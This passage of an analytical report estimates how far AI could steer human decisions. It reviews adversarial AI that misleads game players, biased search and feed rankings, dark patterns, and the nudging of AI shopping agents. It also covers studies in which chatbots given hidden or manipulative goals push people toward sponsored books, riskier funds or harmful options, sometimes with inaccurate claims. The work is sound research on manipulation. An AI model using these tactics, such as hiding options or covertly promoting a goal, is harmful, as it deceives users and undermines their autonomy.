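Personal predictions matter only if people respond differently. Suppose that a detail has no effect on average but that its effect varies between people, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of s percentage points. The AI gives each person whichever setting it expects to work better on them. If its predictions of the individual effects have a correlation of ρ with the true ones, then

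gain over giving everyone the same setting ≈ 0.4 × ρ × s

If s is 10 points, an AI would gain 4 points from perfect predictions, 2.4 from predictions with a correlation of 0.6, and 0.8 from predictions with a correlation of 0.2. If s is 2 points, it would gain only 0.8 even from perfect predictions. The independent replications of priming found no more variation between studies than chance would produce. This gives little reason to expect a large s for primes, although differences between individuals could still cancel out within each study.

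Finding out who responds to a detail also takes more data than measuring its average effect. An AI would need about 314,000 decisions to detect that a detail adds one point more in one half of the population than in the other. That is four times as many as it needs to detect an average effect of one point. If it doesn't know in advance which characteristic separates responsive people from the rest, it has to test many characteristics, and the winner's curse applies to those tests too.

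The booster trial gives some idea of how much personal information can add. The message that had raised vaccinations most after 30 days suggested an appointment on the same day of the week, at the same time and in the same pharmacy as the patient's last vaccination there. It raised vaccinations by 1.20 percentage points, compared with 1.01 for the standard reminder, a difference of about two people in 1,000. Reliably detecting a difference that small takes about 225,000 people per message, and Milkman and colleagues had more than 490,000.

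Even that small gain may not come from the personal information, because the message also encouraged patients to make a plan, which the standard reminder did not. By 90 days its lead had disappeared, and a message that mentioned a recommendation from the Centers for Disease Control was just as effective. Convenience is also a reason to accept an appointment, since it saves the patient some effort.

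This trial used only a few facts about each patient, and a pharmacy knows far less about its customers than an AI in their homes would. The trial also assigned messages to patients at random, so it doesn't show how well a machine could have chosen the best message for each one.

### An AI that steered players in simple games

The most direct evidence that an AI can learn to steer individuals comes from *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020). The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate how people play a game, using records of ordinary play. They then trained a second AI, the adversary, over many thousands of games against this simulated person, far more than any human could have played. The adversary earned points whenever the simulated person did what the researchers wanted. Finally, they tested the adversary on real people recruited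 online.

In the first game, players chose repeatedly between a square on the left of the screen and one on the right. A smiling face meant they had won a cent, and a sad face meant they had won nothing. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game, so it could not give one side more rewards than the other.

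The simulated player was based on the records of 484 people. When 157 new people played against the adversary, they chose the square it favoured 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards. The simulated player chose it 76.4% of the time, so the adversary was less effective against real people.

The adversary worked mainly by controlling what players found out. It began by rewarding the favoured square several times in a row. Once a player had settled on that square, the adversary assigned rewards to the other one, where the player was unlikely to discover them. It then rewarded the favoured square only occasionally, to save rewards for later, and briefly gave more if the player began to stray. Some simulated players tended to try the other square once, win nothing and go straight back. The adversary learned to put a reward on that square just after they had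 left it.

These tactics depended on a good model of the player. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard formula for learning from rewards, and it steered that formula's choices 73.4% of the time. The same adversary steered the simulated human's choices only 58.1% of the time. An AI with a plausible but wrong theory of how someone learns would lose most of its influence.

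The second game tested attention. Players saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for all but the rare 10%. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes. It received no information about how the individual player was doing, and it placed more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes. Players averaged 11.7 mistakes, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

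The order of the shapes is an incidental factor, since it gives nobody a reason to press the wrong key. The result is therefore some evidence that an AI can find a useful arrangement of trivial details by itself. But the effect was about two extra mistakes in 350 responses, and these were lapses of attention in a fast, dull task rather than changes of mind.

In the third game, players received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could entrust some of it to the adversary. The researchers tripled whatever a player handed over, and the adversary decided how much to give back. One version, trained to earn as much as possible, repaid generously early on to win people's trust, then cut repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner who made random repayments. Another version, trained to equalise the two sides' earnings, narrowed the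 gap.

Rewards and repayments give people reasons for their choices. Someone trying to win money has good reason to choose the square that has paid more often, and a partner's generous repayments are some evidence that the partner is trustworthy. The players responded sensibly to evidence that the adversary had arranged to mislead them. This is closer to fraud than to changing a trivial detail, such as serving porridge, and it shows how much an AI can achieve by controlling the consequences of people's choices.

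### How much the AI added

A simpler program later did as well in the game with two squares. In *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019), Dan and Loewenstein announced a competition to bias people's choices in nearly the same game, with 100 choices and 25 rewards on each side. More than 3,500 people played. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem entered a short set of rules that they wrote by hand on the theory that people like regular patterns (*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, 2025).

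The favoured side gave a reward on every second click at first, then every third, fourth and fifth. If a player tried the other side, the pattern stopped until the player came back. The rules assigned most of the other side's rewards to moments when the player seemed committed to the pattern and so was likely to miss them, and the rest to the end. Players chose the favoured side 69.8% of the time, almost exactly the figure Dezfouli's adversary reached with different players.

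A trained AI was therefore unnecessary for this game, although the same training method also worked in two other games without anyone having to devise a theory for each. Comparing the hand-written rules with the other entries is more informative about personal targeting. The rules reacted to what each player did, and they beat the best schedule fixed in advance by roughly 5 percentage points. This lead suggests that most of the influence was available without adjusting to individuals, and some of the lead may come from the pattern rather than the adjustment.

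The organisers' paper, *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), concludes that mathematical models of choice were more successful than psychological intuition. According to Technion UK (2025), the winning schedule was built on CATIE, a model that combines several tendencies, such as sticking with the previous choice and following recent trends. The organisers' comparison apparently covers only schedules fixed in advance, so it need not contradict the success of the hand-written rules.

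Some people were much easier to steer than others. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues fitted very small neural networks to how people played two of these games. They found that a measure of people's ordinary behaviour predicted how susceptible they would be, with a correlation of 0.60 in absolute value. About 36% of people resisted the manipulation. An AI could therefore pick out the easier targets before it started, but it would be relying on their behaviour in the same game, which is far better information than anyone usually has about how a person will handle a new and serious decision.

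Shani-Narkiss and colleagues accept that their rules might work less well outside the laboratory, but they think better-designed rules could have a stronger effect. The games favoured the controller because players knew nothing about the squares except what the controller showed them, had only a few cents at stake, and made the same choice repeatedly.

### One person, one decision

Even unlimited data about other people wouldn't show whether a detail swayed a particular person. As in the earlier drug example, a perfect experiment on thousands of officers would show how breakfast changed the share who reported an alarm, but not which officers it swayed. Each officer eats only one of the breakfasts before a given alarm, so adding more officers wouldn't help.

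It would help the AI to have information that divides the officers into groups whose members behave more alike. If everyone in a group reports after eggs and nobody does after porridge, the AI knows how breakfast affects each member's decision. An AI that lived with people could record their sleep, moods and conversations, and might find divisions that no researcher has thought of. But each division leaves fewer people in each group to learn from, and few people have ever had to judge a warning of nuclear war.

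A more capable AI could try to predict what Petrov would do from its general knowledge of him, as a friend might. But a model fitted to ordinary behaviour might fail in an extraordinary situation. Dezfouli and colleagues noticed this problem even in their simple games, where a successful adversary leads players into situations that the training data didn't cover, making the simulated player least reliable. They suggest collecting new data in those situations and training again, which is possible with a game but not with a decision that happens once.

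Greater predictability also doesn't necessarily mean greater leverage. Suppose an AI knows Petrov well enough to predict, without checking what he ate, that he is 99% likely to stay silent. Suppose also that he eats eggs on half of his mornings, chosen at random. Since he reports only 1% of the time, he can't report more than 2% of the time after eggs, or those mornings alone would bring the total above 1%. Serving him eggs would then add at most one percentage point to the chance of a report. In general, a detail can't have much leverage over a person's decision if it is already common in her life and the decision is predictable without it.

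The limit is weaker for rare details. If Petrov ate eggs only one morning in 100, he could report every time he ate them and still have an overall reporting rate of 1%. An AI could look for such details, but because they are rare, it would have less experience of their effects.

If Petrov's decision was not predictable from his reasons and character, breakfast could have mattered more, but the AI would have needed to know his brain state in great detail to predict how. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small measurement errors grow exponentially. If they double every two days, measuring everything a thousand times more accurately extends a forecast by only about 20 days. Nobody knows whether a decision made at midnight depends on breakfast in this way. If it does, better sensors would help the AI more than greater intelligence, but they too would soon reach their limit.

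More capable AI will probably get better at forecasting average responses and at learning people's daily habits. It may also learn to predict serious decisions well from what a person believes and cares about. To predict Petrov's decision this way, an AI would have needed to know that he expected a real attack to involve many missiles and that he trusted the radar operators. With that knowledge, it could have influenced him far more by changing how many missiles appeared on his screen than by changing whether he ate porridge.

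## How much influence do feeds, search results and shop designs have?

Software already decides the order of Facebook posts and search results, and which product an online shop shows first. Researchers have varied these arrangements at random, sometimes for millions of people at once. Their experiments are the closest available evidence on how much an AI could influence people's decisions by controlling their surroundings.

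### Moods and votes on Facebook

To test whether moods spread between friends, Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock had Facebook hide posts from the news feeds of 689,003 people for a week in January 2012. For some users, the software left out between 10% and 90% of the posts that contained a positive word, and for others it did the same with negative words. Control groups lost a comparable share of posts at random.

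When users saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points (d = 0.02), and the share of negative words rose by even less (d = 0.001). On the conversion used throughout, a d of 0.02 would raise a 50% share to 50.8%. Word choice is also an imperfect measure of mood, since people who see less good news have less of it to reply to.

*Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood Manipulation Experiment* quotes Kramer and his co-authors' argument that "even small effects can have large aggregated consequences" on a network of that size. That is true of the total number of gloomy posts, but an effect that small gives nobody much control over one user. The journal's editor, Verma, later wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook's practices may not have fully respected informed consent or the chance to opt out.

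Voting is a more serious outcome, and public records show who voted. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million American adults a message at the top of the feed. It encouraged them to vote, linked to a list of polling places, and had an "I Voted" button beside the faces of up to six friends who had clicked it. Another 611,000 users saw the message without the faces, and 613,000 saw no message. Bond, Fariss and colleagues matched 6.3 million users to voting records in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (2012). Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among users who saw their friends' faces than in either of the other groups, or about one extra voter for every 256 people.

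The message without faces had no detectable effect, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect of half a percentage point. Friends' faces are a form of social pressure, because they show a user that people she knows have voted and may notice whether she does. Bond and colleagues estimated that the message's effect also spread between close friends, and that this spread accounted for 280,000 of the 340,000 extra votes.

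In *Social influence and political mobilization* (2017), Jones, Bond and colleagues repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election, with 15 million users matched to voting records. Turnout was 74.08% among users eligible for both the message and news of friends who had voted, and 73.91% among those eligible for neither, a gap that could be due to chance. After the team adjusted for who had voted in 2010, the estimated difference was 0.24 percentage points, with a range from 0.03 to 0.44. Presidential campaigns already contact most of the people who might be persuaded to vote, so a message may have less effect in those elections.

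A company could favor one side in an election by showing the message only to that side's supporters. If ten million of them saw it and their turnout rose by 0.39 percentage points, that side would gain 39,000 votes. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000.

### Changing what the feed contains

Later trials changed the feed for much longer. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Facebook's parent company, Meta, ran several experiments on users who had agreed to take part. For three months, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) showed Facebook and Instagram users the newest posts first instead of the usual ranking. Users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. In another experiment, with 23,377 Facebook users, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut content from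 like-minded sources by about a third. This had no detectable effect on any of their eight main measures of attitudes.

Critics pointed out that Meta had taken emergency steps against misinformation around the election, so the control groups did not see Facebook's ordinary feed. People also hear about a presidential election from many other sources, which limits the effect any one feed can have.

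Two experiments on the social network X did find effects. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Showing them more or fewer posts hostile to political opponents changed their feelings about the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) assigned nearly 5,000 users to a chronological feed or to X's algorithmic one for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards conservative positions on some current issues. Those who switched to the chronological feed did not move the other way, apparently because they still followed the conservative accounts they had found through the algorithm.

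This last result suggests a way for a small influence to build up, which was missing from the baseball analogy. A feed that gets somebody to follow a new account changes what she reads for months. The influence then comes from the account's arguments and news, which are reason-giving factors.

### Search results and undecided voters

People usually use a search engine because they don't know something, so they see its ranking when they are easiest to influence. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported five experiments on this in 2015, and Epstein (2023) included their paper in testimony to the US Senate.

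In the largest American experiment, 2,100 people recruited online imagined voting in Australia's 2010 election, in which the main candidates were Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott. Few participants knew anything about either. They read short introductions, said how they would vote, used a mock search engine to explore 30 real web pages, and then voted again. All of them could reach the same pages, and only the order differed:

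| Order of the results | Chose Gillard before searching | Chose Gillard afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pages favouring Gillard first | 45% | 70% |
| Alternating | 48% | 54% |
| Pages favouring Abbott first | 45% | 33% |

Compared with the alternating list, an order biased toward Gillard gained her 16 percentage points, and one biased toward Abbott gained him 21. Both gains are far larger than any effect of ballot order. Of the participants, 91% showed no sign of noticing the bias.

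Epstein and Robertson reported a higher number, a "vote manipulation power" of 37.1%. They added up the votes that the favoured candidates gained in the two biased groups (172 and 88) and divided by the 701 votes those candidates had at the start. In *Watching the watchers*, the computer scientist Katharina Zweig objects that this adds together shifts in opposite directions, although a real manipulator would favour only one candidate. The figure makes sense when two candidates start level, because it then equals the winner's margin. A candidate who rises from 50% to 68.5% wins by 37 points. But only 18.5% of the voters have changed sides, so 37% is not the share of voters who can be swayed.

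The effect was much smaller in a real campaign. During India's 2014 election, Epstein and Robertson recruited 2,150 people who had not yet voted and said they were undecided, and showed each of them search results that favoured one of the three main candidates. The combined measure was 10.6%. Zweig recalculated the effect as the share of all participants that each candidate gained, and found it was between 2% and 4%. The study had no group that saw neutral results, so some of that gain may have come from simply reading about the candidates.

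Two much larger figures, "20% or more" and 80%, are often quoted. The first, from Epstein and Robertson, depends on excluding 56 Indian participants who turned against the candidate the results favoured, which raised the measure from 10.6% to 19.8%. Epstein and Robertson reasoned that a search engine could learn not to show such people biased results, but it would have to identify them beforehand. The 80% figure comes from moderate Republicans in the American experiment, one of many subgroups the researchers examined, and Zweig compares singling it out to throwing a die until a run of sixes turns up.

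Participants in India knew the candidates well, which probably explains much of the difference between the two countries. In the American experiment, too, the combined measure was lower among people who said they knew the candidates well (19.3%) than among those who knew little about them (38.7%).

Epstein's group has since replicated the effect several times. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, found a shift of 39.0%. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, chose people without strong views and found shifts of 25.0% on artificial intelligence, 30.9% on fracking and 17.8% on whether people are born gay. *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)* reports a shift of 51.5% from reordering YouTube videos. These figures use the same kind of combined measure, so the share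 of people who changed sides was roughly half as large. The experiments recorded what people said shortly after searching, not how they later voted.

The effect on an election also depends on how many voters are open to influence. As Brookings' *Can search results swing an election* notes, not all voters look up the candidates on a search engine. Suppose a tenth of the electorate is undecided and searches for the candidates, and a biased ranking persuades 3% of them. The favoured candidate gains 0.3% of the vote, which would change only a very close result.

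### Is it the order or the reading?

The order of a list determines what people read, even though it looks incidental. Epstein and Li's search engine showed six results per page, and all those on the first page favoured the same side, so anyone who stopped there read only that side's argument.

Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021), in *This Is Not What We Ordered*, separated the two explanations in a preregistered experiment. They gave people with mild opinions a single page of ten search results on a disputed topic, such as whether zoos should exist. Each page had equal numbers of results for and against, and only their order varied. Most participants changed their attitude to some degree after reading, but the order did not affect how much. An unplanned analysis suggested that people moved towards whichever view most of the pages they read supported.

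One null result cannot rule out a small effect of order, but it suggests that a biased ranking works mostly by controlling which arguments the reader sees. The AI in the game with two squares steered players similarly, by hiding rewards where they were unlikely to look.

### Shops that make it hard to refuse

Some websites push customers harder, using what designers call dark patterns, which lead people into decisions they would otherwise have rejected. Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz (2021) tested several on a large sample of American adults, who believed they were being offered a real and costly data protection plan.

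When participants could simply accept or decline, 11.3% accepted. A mild version that marked acceptance as "recommended" and made people who wanted to refuse click through further questions raised acceptance to 25.8%. An aggressive version added screens of information that participants had to wait through and a confusingly worded question, and 41.9% accepted.

In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested the methods separately. Hiding the cost, asking trick questions and obstructing refusal worked best. Emotionally loaded wording and claims about how many others had signed up had moderate effects, and messages urging people to act now had no effect. A higher price did not put off people who were shown dark patterns.

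Obstruction works without changing anyone's mind. A person can be certain she doesn't want the plan and still give up on the fourth screen because refusing is no longer worth the trouble. Suppose 88.7% of people want to refuse, and each extra screen makes a tenth of those still refusing give in. After four screens, 0.887 × 0.9⁴, or 58%, are still refusing and 42% have accepted. This example is invented, but it shows how minor inconveniences can add up to about the acceptance rate in the aggressive version.

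A hidden cost instead changes what people think they are agreeing to. Colour and wording can do neither of these things unless they hide the option to refuse or mislead people about it. Otherwise, they have to make people want something they did not want before, which the evidence on priming and letters suggests is difficult.

Companies stand to gain from this difference. Ariobumi's *From Nudge to Hypernudge* reports that the Federal Trade Commission took action against Amazon in June 2023, alleging that it steered customers into Prime subscriptions and then made cancelling difficult.

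### Music, warmth and light

An AI that ran a home or a shop could also control its physical atmosphere. In 1997, Adrian North, David Hargreaves and Jennifer McKendrick reported an experiment in which they played French or German music beside a supermarket's wine display for two weeks. On days with French music, customers bought 40 bottles of French wine and 8 of German. On days with German music, they bought 12 of French and 22 of German.

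The French share therefore rose by 48 percentage points, from 35% to 83%. If the music caused all of that rise, it had more leverage than almost any nudge. But the result rests on 82 bottles from one shop, and the music changed from day to day, so other differences between days, such as the weather, may have affected what customers bought. Most customers also probably had no strong preference between the wines. The result is weak grounds for expecting an effect this large elsewhere, especially on choices that matter to the buyer.

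Ronald Milliman found in 1982 that a supermarket sold 38% more when it played slow music rather than fast music. Customers also walked more slowly, so they may have bought more because they spent longer among the shelves. In 2017, Holger Roschk and colleagues pooled experiments on shop atmospheres and found that music and scent had small to moderate effects, mostly on customers' pleasure and stated intentions. These averages are open to the same publication bias as the average for nudges, and pleasing customers doesn't necessarily lead them to buy what the shop wants.

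Close replications have not supported the claim that temperature affects decisions. In 2008 Lawrence Williams and John Bargh reported that people who had held a warm pad were more likely to choose a gift for a friend over one for themselves. Dermot Lynott and colleagues repeated the experiment with 861 people in 2014 and found no such effect. In the best-known story about light, workers at the Hawthorne factory near Chicago in the 1920s supposedly produced more after every change in the lighting. Steven Levitt and John List recovered the original data and reported in 2011 that it did not show this pattern.

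Comfort can be a reason for a decision. People leave a room that is too hot and stay longer in a pleasant one. A system that controls the temperature could use this to influence how long someone spends near a product, though that falls far short of determining what they think of it.

### Presentation that adapts to each person

Most of these designs are the same for everyone. The legal scholar Karen Yeung coined the word "hypernudge" for presentation that software keeps adjusting to each person based on that person's past responses. Ariobumi lists four features that Stuart Mills uses to distinguish a hypernudge from an ordinary nudge: it is personal, changes in real time, relies on prediction, and is easy to miss. Amazon's recommendations are an example, because they depend on what a customer has browsed and bought.

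Such systems are common, but that doesn't show how much adapting the nudge adds. To measure that, a company would have to randomly assign customers to no nudge, the best fixed nudge or an adaptive one. The nearest published comparison comes from the game with two squares, where rules that reacted to each player beat the best fixed schedule by roughly 5 percentage points.

Higher sales also wouldn't show whether a shop had steered its customers or found people who wanted the product. A shop that recommends walking boots to keen walkers will sell more boots than one that recommends them to everybody, because keen walkers want them. Steering a customer would mean getting her to buy something that she would have rejected with the same information and a neutral display.

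### When an AI does the shopping

Some people now ask an AI agent to buy things for them and no longer look at the shop themselves. Whoever controls the shop's page can then influence the purchase by influencing the agent.

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, gave 17 language models a choice between two similar products in a simulated online shop. In some trials they added a line under one product's name, for example calling it a best seller or the top pick of Wirecutter, a review site. Thirty people made 1,500 choices between the same pairs. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being chosen:

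| Feature | People | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen first | 4.0 | 16.7 | −9.2 | 88.8 |
| Higher rating | 5.0 | 61.8 | 46.7 | 2.9 |
| Lower price | 9.4 | 24.5 | 32.5 | −0.9 |
| Added line | 9.9 | 13.4 | 37.2 | 0.5 |

Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more susceptible than people on every dimension they measured. The average effect of the four features supports this, at about 7 points for people and between 13 and 31 for the models. The evidence is less clear for the added line, because only eight of the 17 models responded to it more strongly than people did. The line had its largest effect, 62 points for GPT-4o, when both products had the same rating and price, but the researchers did not test people in that condition.

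Ratings, prices and, usually, expert recommendations are also reasons to choose a product, so an agent that knows nothing about its user's tastes can reasonably follow them. When the instructions said that the user did not trust experts, the effect of expert recommendations nearly disappeared. The effect of product order is harder to justify. GPT-4.1 Nano almost always chose the first product shown, and when ratings were equal, most of the other models tended to choose the second.

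Newer models are still easy to steer when they have little other information. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026), 3,600 agents running on six models bought groceries from a simulated shop with two products in each category. Without a nudge, the agents chose the target product half the time. When the shop had already selected it, they kept it 92% of the time, or 86% if they reasoned at length first. When the shop labelled it as having the highest customer satisfaction, they chose it 96% of the time, or 98% with more reasoning. Longer reasoning thus made agents somewhat more willing to overrule a default, but also slightly more likely to follow the label.

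These agents chose between similar groceries for a user who had expressed no preference, and Halimeh and colleagues did not also test people. As a rough comparison, the average default effect in human studies (d = 0.68) would raise an option's share of choices from 50% to 75%.

Agents also remove the main obstacle to learning what sways a one-off decision, because a seller can give the same model the same choice thousands of times, changing one word each time. Cherep and colleagues, for example, ran more than 80,000 trials. With that many trials, sellers can measure even very small effects on an agent, although they can't see a user's private instructions, and a new version of the model may respond differently.

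Sellers may already be adapting, perhaps without meaning to. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) analysed more than six million product listings on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers. They had one language model select products and measured how well another could predict those selections from the listings' text. After the release of ChatGPT, the text became 0.143 bits more informative about the selections, over 40% of the largest possible increase. Human readers showed little or no such change.

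A clearer listing can also make a product easier to reject, so more predictable decisions are not necessarily more favourable. The data are also observational, though Frey and Ethayarajh found that the growth of AI-written text could not explain the change. If the trend continues, shoppers who delegate to an AI will depend on pages written partly to influence that AI.

### From the background to the options

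The influences that a controller of somebody's surroundings could use on people can be put in a rough order:

| What the controller changes | Example | Change in the share of people |
|---|---|---|
| The background | Emotional posts in a Facebook feed | Under 1 point, converted from d = 0.02 |
| The order of familiar options | Names on a ballot with party labels | None detected for major-party candidates |
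| The order of unfamiliar options | Names on a ballot without party labels | About 3 points |
| What people read first | Search results about candidates | 2–4 points in India, 16–21 in the American experiment |
| The effort and clarity of refusing | Dark patterns in Luguri and Strahilevitz's first experiment | 15–31 points |
| What happens if people do nothing | Car insurance in two American states | 55 points, some of it perhaps due to other differences |
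| Which options people have | A dish that the kitchen doesn't serve | Everyone who would have chosen it |

Influence grows as the controller moves from changing the atmosphere around a choice to changing what people know about it, and then to changing what they can do. The examples differ in what was at stake and how much people knew, so their exact figures are not comparable. A default for an unpleasant medical appointment, for instance, would have much less influence than one for insurance. But those differences alone don't easily explain the pattern.

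Removing options can strongly influence a person's choice even when several good ones remain. Suppose a woman asks an AI to find her a flat, five would suit her equally well, and the AI wants her to take a particular one. She has a 20% chance of taking it if the AI shows her all five, and a 50% chance if the AI shows her only that flat and one other. That gain of 30 percentage points corresponds to d = 0.84, a larger effect than that of the average default, and the AI can achieve it without saying anything false or making the flat look better.

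She can escape this influence by searching for herself, or by asking for a flat she already knows about. Both are easy if she uses the AI as one source among several, but much harder if it also handles her searches, messages and news, because she may never learn that the other three flats exist.

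## Is conversation a stronger means of influence than the surroundings?

An AI that shows a woman only two flats can also talk to her about them. It can praise one, mention noisy neighbours at the other and answer her doubts as she raises them. Its claims give her reasons to choose one flat over the other, even if they aren't true. Since late 2024, researchers have tested this kind of influence on more than 100,000 people.

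### Books on a list and books in a chat

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared the two kinds of influence directly. The researchers asked 2,012 American e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. They had secretly made a random fifth of the books "sponsored", so people unaffected by the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

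When a search page listed the sponsored books first, 22.4% of people chose one, a share that chance could explain. When a chatbot put the sponsored book first in a row of suggestions but described every book neutrally, 26.8% did. When the chatbot was also instructed to promote the sponsored book, the share rose to 61.2%. The position on the screen was the same in both chats, so the persuasion added 34 percentage points. Using the same conversion as the rest of this report, that is d = 0.90, compared with 0.68 for the average default. Even a chatbot instructed to hide its intentions got 40.7% of people to choose a sponsored book.

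The openly persuasive chatbots wrote roughly 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the other books, and often attached warnings to the others. Sponsored books did best in conversations where the chatbot cast doubt on the alternatives or barely described them. The chatbots chose these tactics themselves, so something else about those conversations may explain the link. But biased search results seem to work in a similar way.

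Participants had little at stake in their choice of book, which presumably made the choice easy to influence. When Salvi and colleagues offered a dollar in place of the book, between 61% and 70% of people in each group took the dollar. Still, people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were no more likely to give up their book than the others, so the chatbot had probably not pushed them into choosing a book they didn't want.

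### A model with instructions to manipulate

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In each country they ran one experiment on public policy, one on investment and one on health supplements. Participants gave their view on a 100-point scale before and after exchanging at least five rounds of messages with the model.

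The model had a hidden goal, such as turning people against police use of live facial recognition or getting them to put more money into the riskier of two funds. One version of its instructions called for manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Another gave only the goal and prohibited deception and invented facts. A third group of participants, used for comparison, read cards with arguments for one side instead of talking to the model, so the results measure what the conversation added beyond one-sided arguments.

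The first three rows of the table cover only people who started on the other side from the cards or the model:

| Outcome | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Switched to the other fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Switched to the other supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
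| Gave up some of a bonus to support a campaign | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Invested a bonus in their chosen funds | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Gave up some of a bonus for a supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model changed what people did much less than what they thought. The differences in donations and supplement spending were small enough to be due to chance. More people invested their bonus after talking to the model, but they put it into whatever mix of funds they had ended up with, which was not always the mix the model favoured.

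Using more manipulative tactics did not reliably make the model more persuasive. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of its messages contained manipulative tactics when its instructions called for them, compared with 8.8% when they did not, but it changed people's minds about equally often in both cases. People changed their beliefs less when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it blamed outsiders or cast doubt on other sources of information. These correlations don't show which tactics work, because the model may have appealed to fear when a person was already resisting.

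Health was an exception, where the model told to manipulate did clearly better than the one told not to deceive. Akbulut and colleagues counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so it is unclear whether the tactics caused the difference. Overall, the model's advantage over the cards was smallest on health. Participants found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable there, perhaps because its safety training made it stick closely to its instructions. The health cards were also more persuasive than the others, possibly because they looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements.

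Indian participants differed from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, they were more willing to sign, pay or seek advice, although their existing views strengthened less. British and American participants differed from each other in five of 12 comparisons. These comparisons combined people who talked to the model with people who read the cards, so they show that responses to the tasks differed by country, but not that the model's influence did.

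### Advisers with a hidden aim

Advice can easily hide influence, because the person has asked for it. In Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, 233 people imagined that they had to buy something, such as a fitness tracker, or deal with a personal problem, such as a conflict with a friend. Each scenario offered one good option and three harmful ones, such as a suspiciously cheap product with hardly any reviews or, for a personal problem, blaming oneself.

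Participants rated the options before and after talking to an assistant for at least ten turns. All three assistants ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One tried to help, another had secret instructions to steer people towards a particular harmful option, and the third had the same instructions plus a list of manipulation strategies from the psychological literature.

| Assistant | Purchases that shifted to a harmful option | Personal problems that did |
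|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and list of strategies | 59.6% | 41.5% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.8% for purchases with the helpful assistant, which would make the gap about 26 points instead of 33.)

The list of strategies had no clear benefit. But the assistant without it also had instructions to think about the user's personality and weaknesses and to choose a strategy. GPT-4o may already have been able to use most of the listed tactics. With only about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

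The choices were hypothetical, so participants risked neither money nor friendships. They also had little information beyond four short descriptions and the assistant's advice. The comparison group received good advice, so the gap between the groups measures the difference between an honest and a dishonest adviser, which is larger than the effect of bad advice compared with none.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

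Political opinions are a harder test, since people often hold them before the conversation starts. For Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. They rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after. The researchers varied the models and their instructions to find out what made them more persuasive:

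| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

Later training mattered more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size but with different later training differed by 3.5 points, more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

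Personalisation had surprisingly little effect. The models received each person's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also facts such as age and party. No method of using this information added as much as one point. An AI that someone had used for years would have far more information about them, but the result gives little support to the idea that the main danger is an AI tailoring its words to each person.

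Persuasive models made many factual claims, and each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points in persuasion. The claims also became less reliable. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors seem to have been a by-product rather than a source of persuasion, because a model told to invent facts was no more persuasive than one told simply to inform.

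Newer models are more persuasive than skilled people in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with several groups of human persuaders. The models moved opinions by about 13 points more than a neutral chat did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, managed 8.3 points, although they had chosen the issues and prepared for hours, and professional canvassers managed 6.9.

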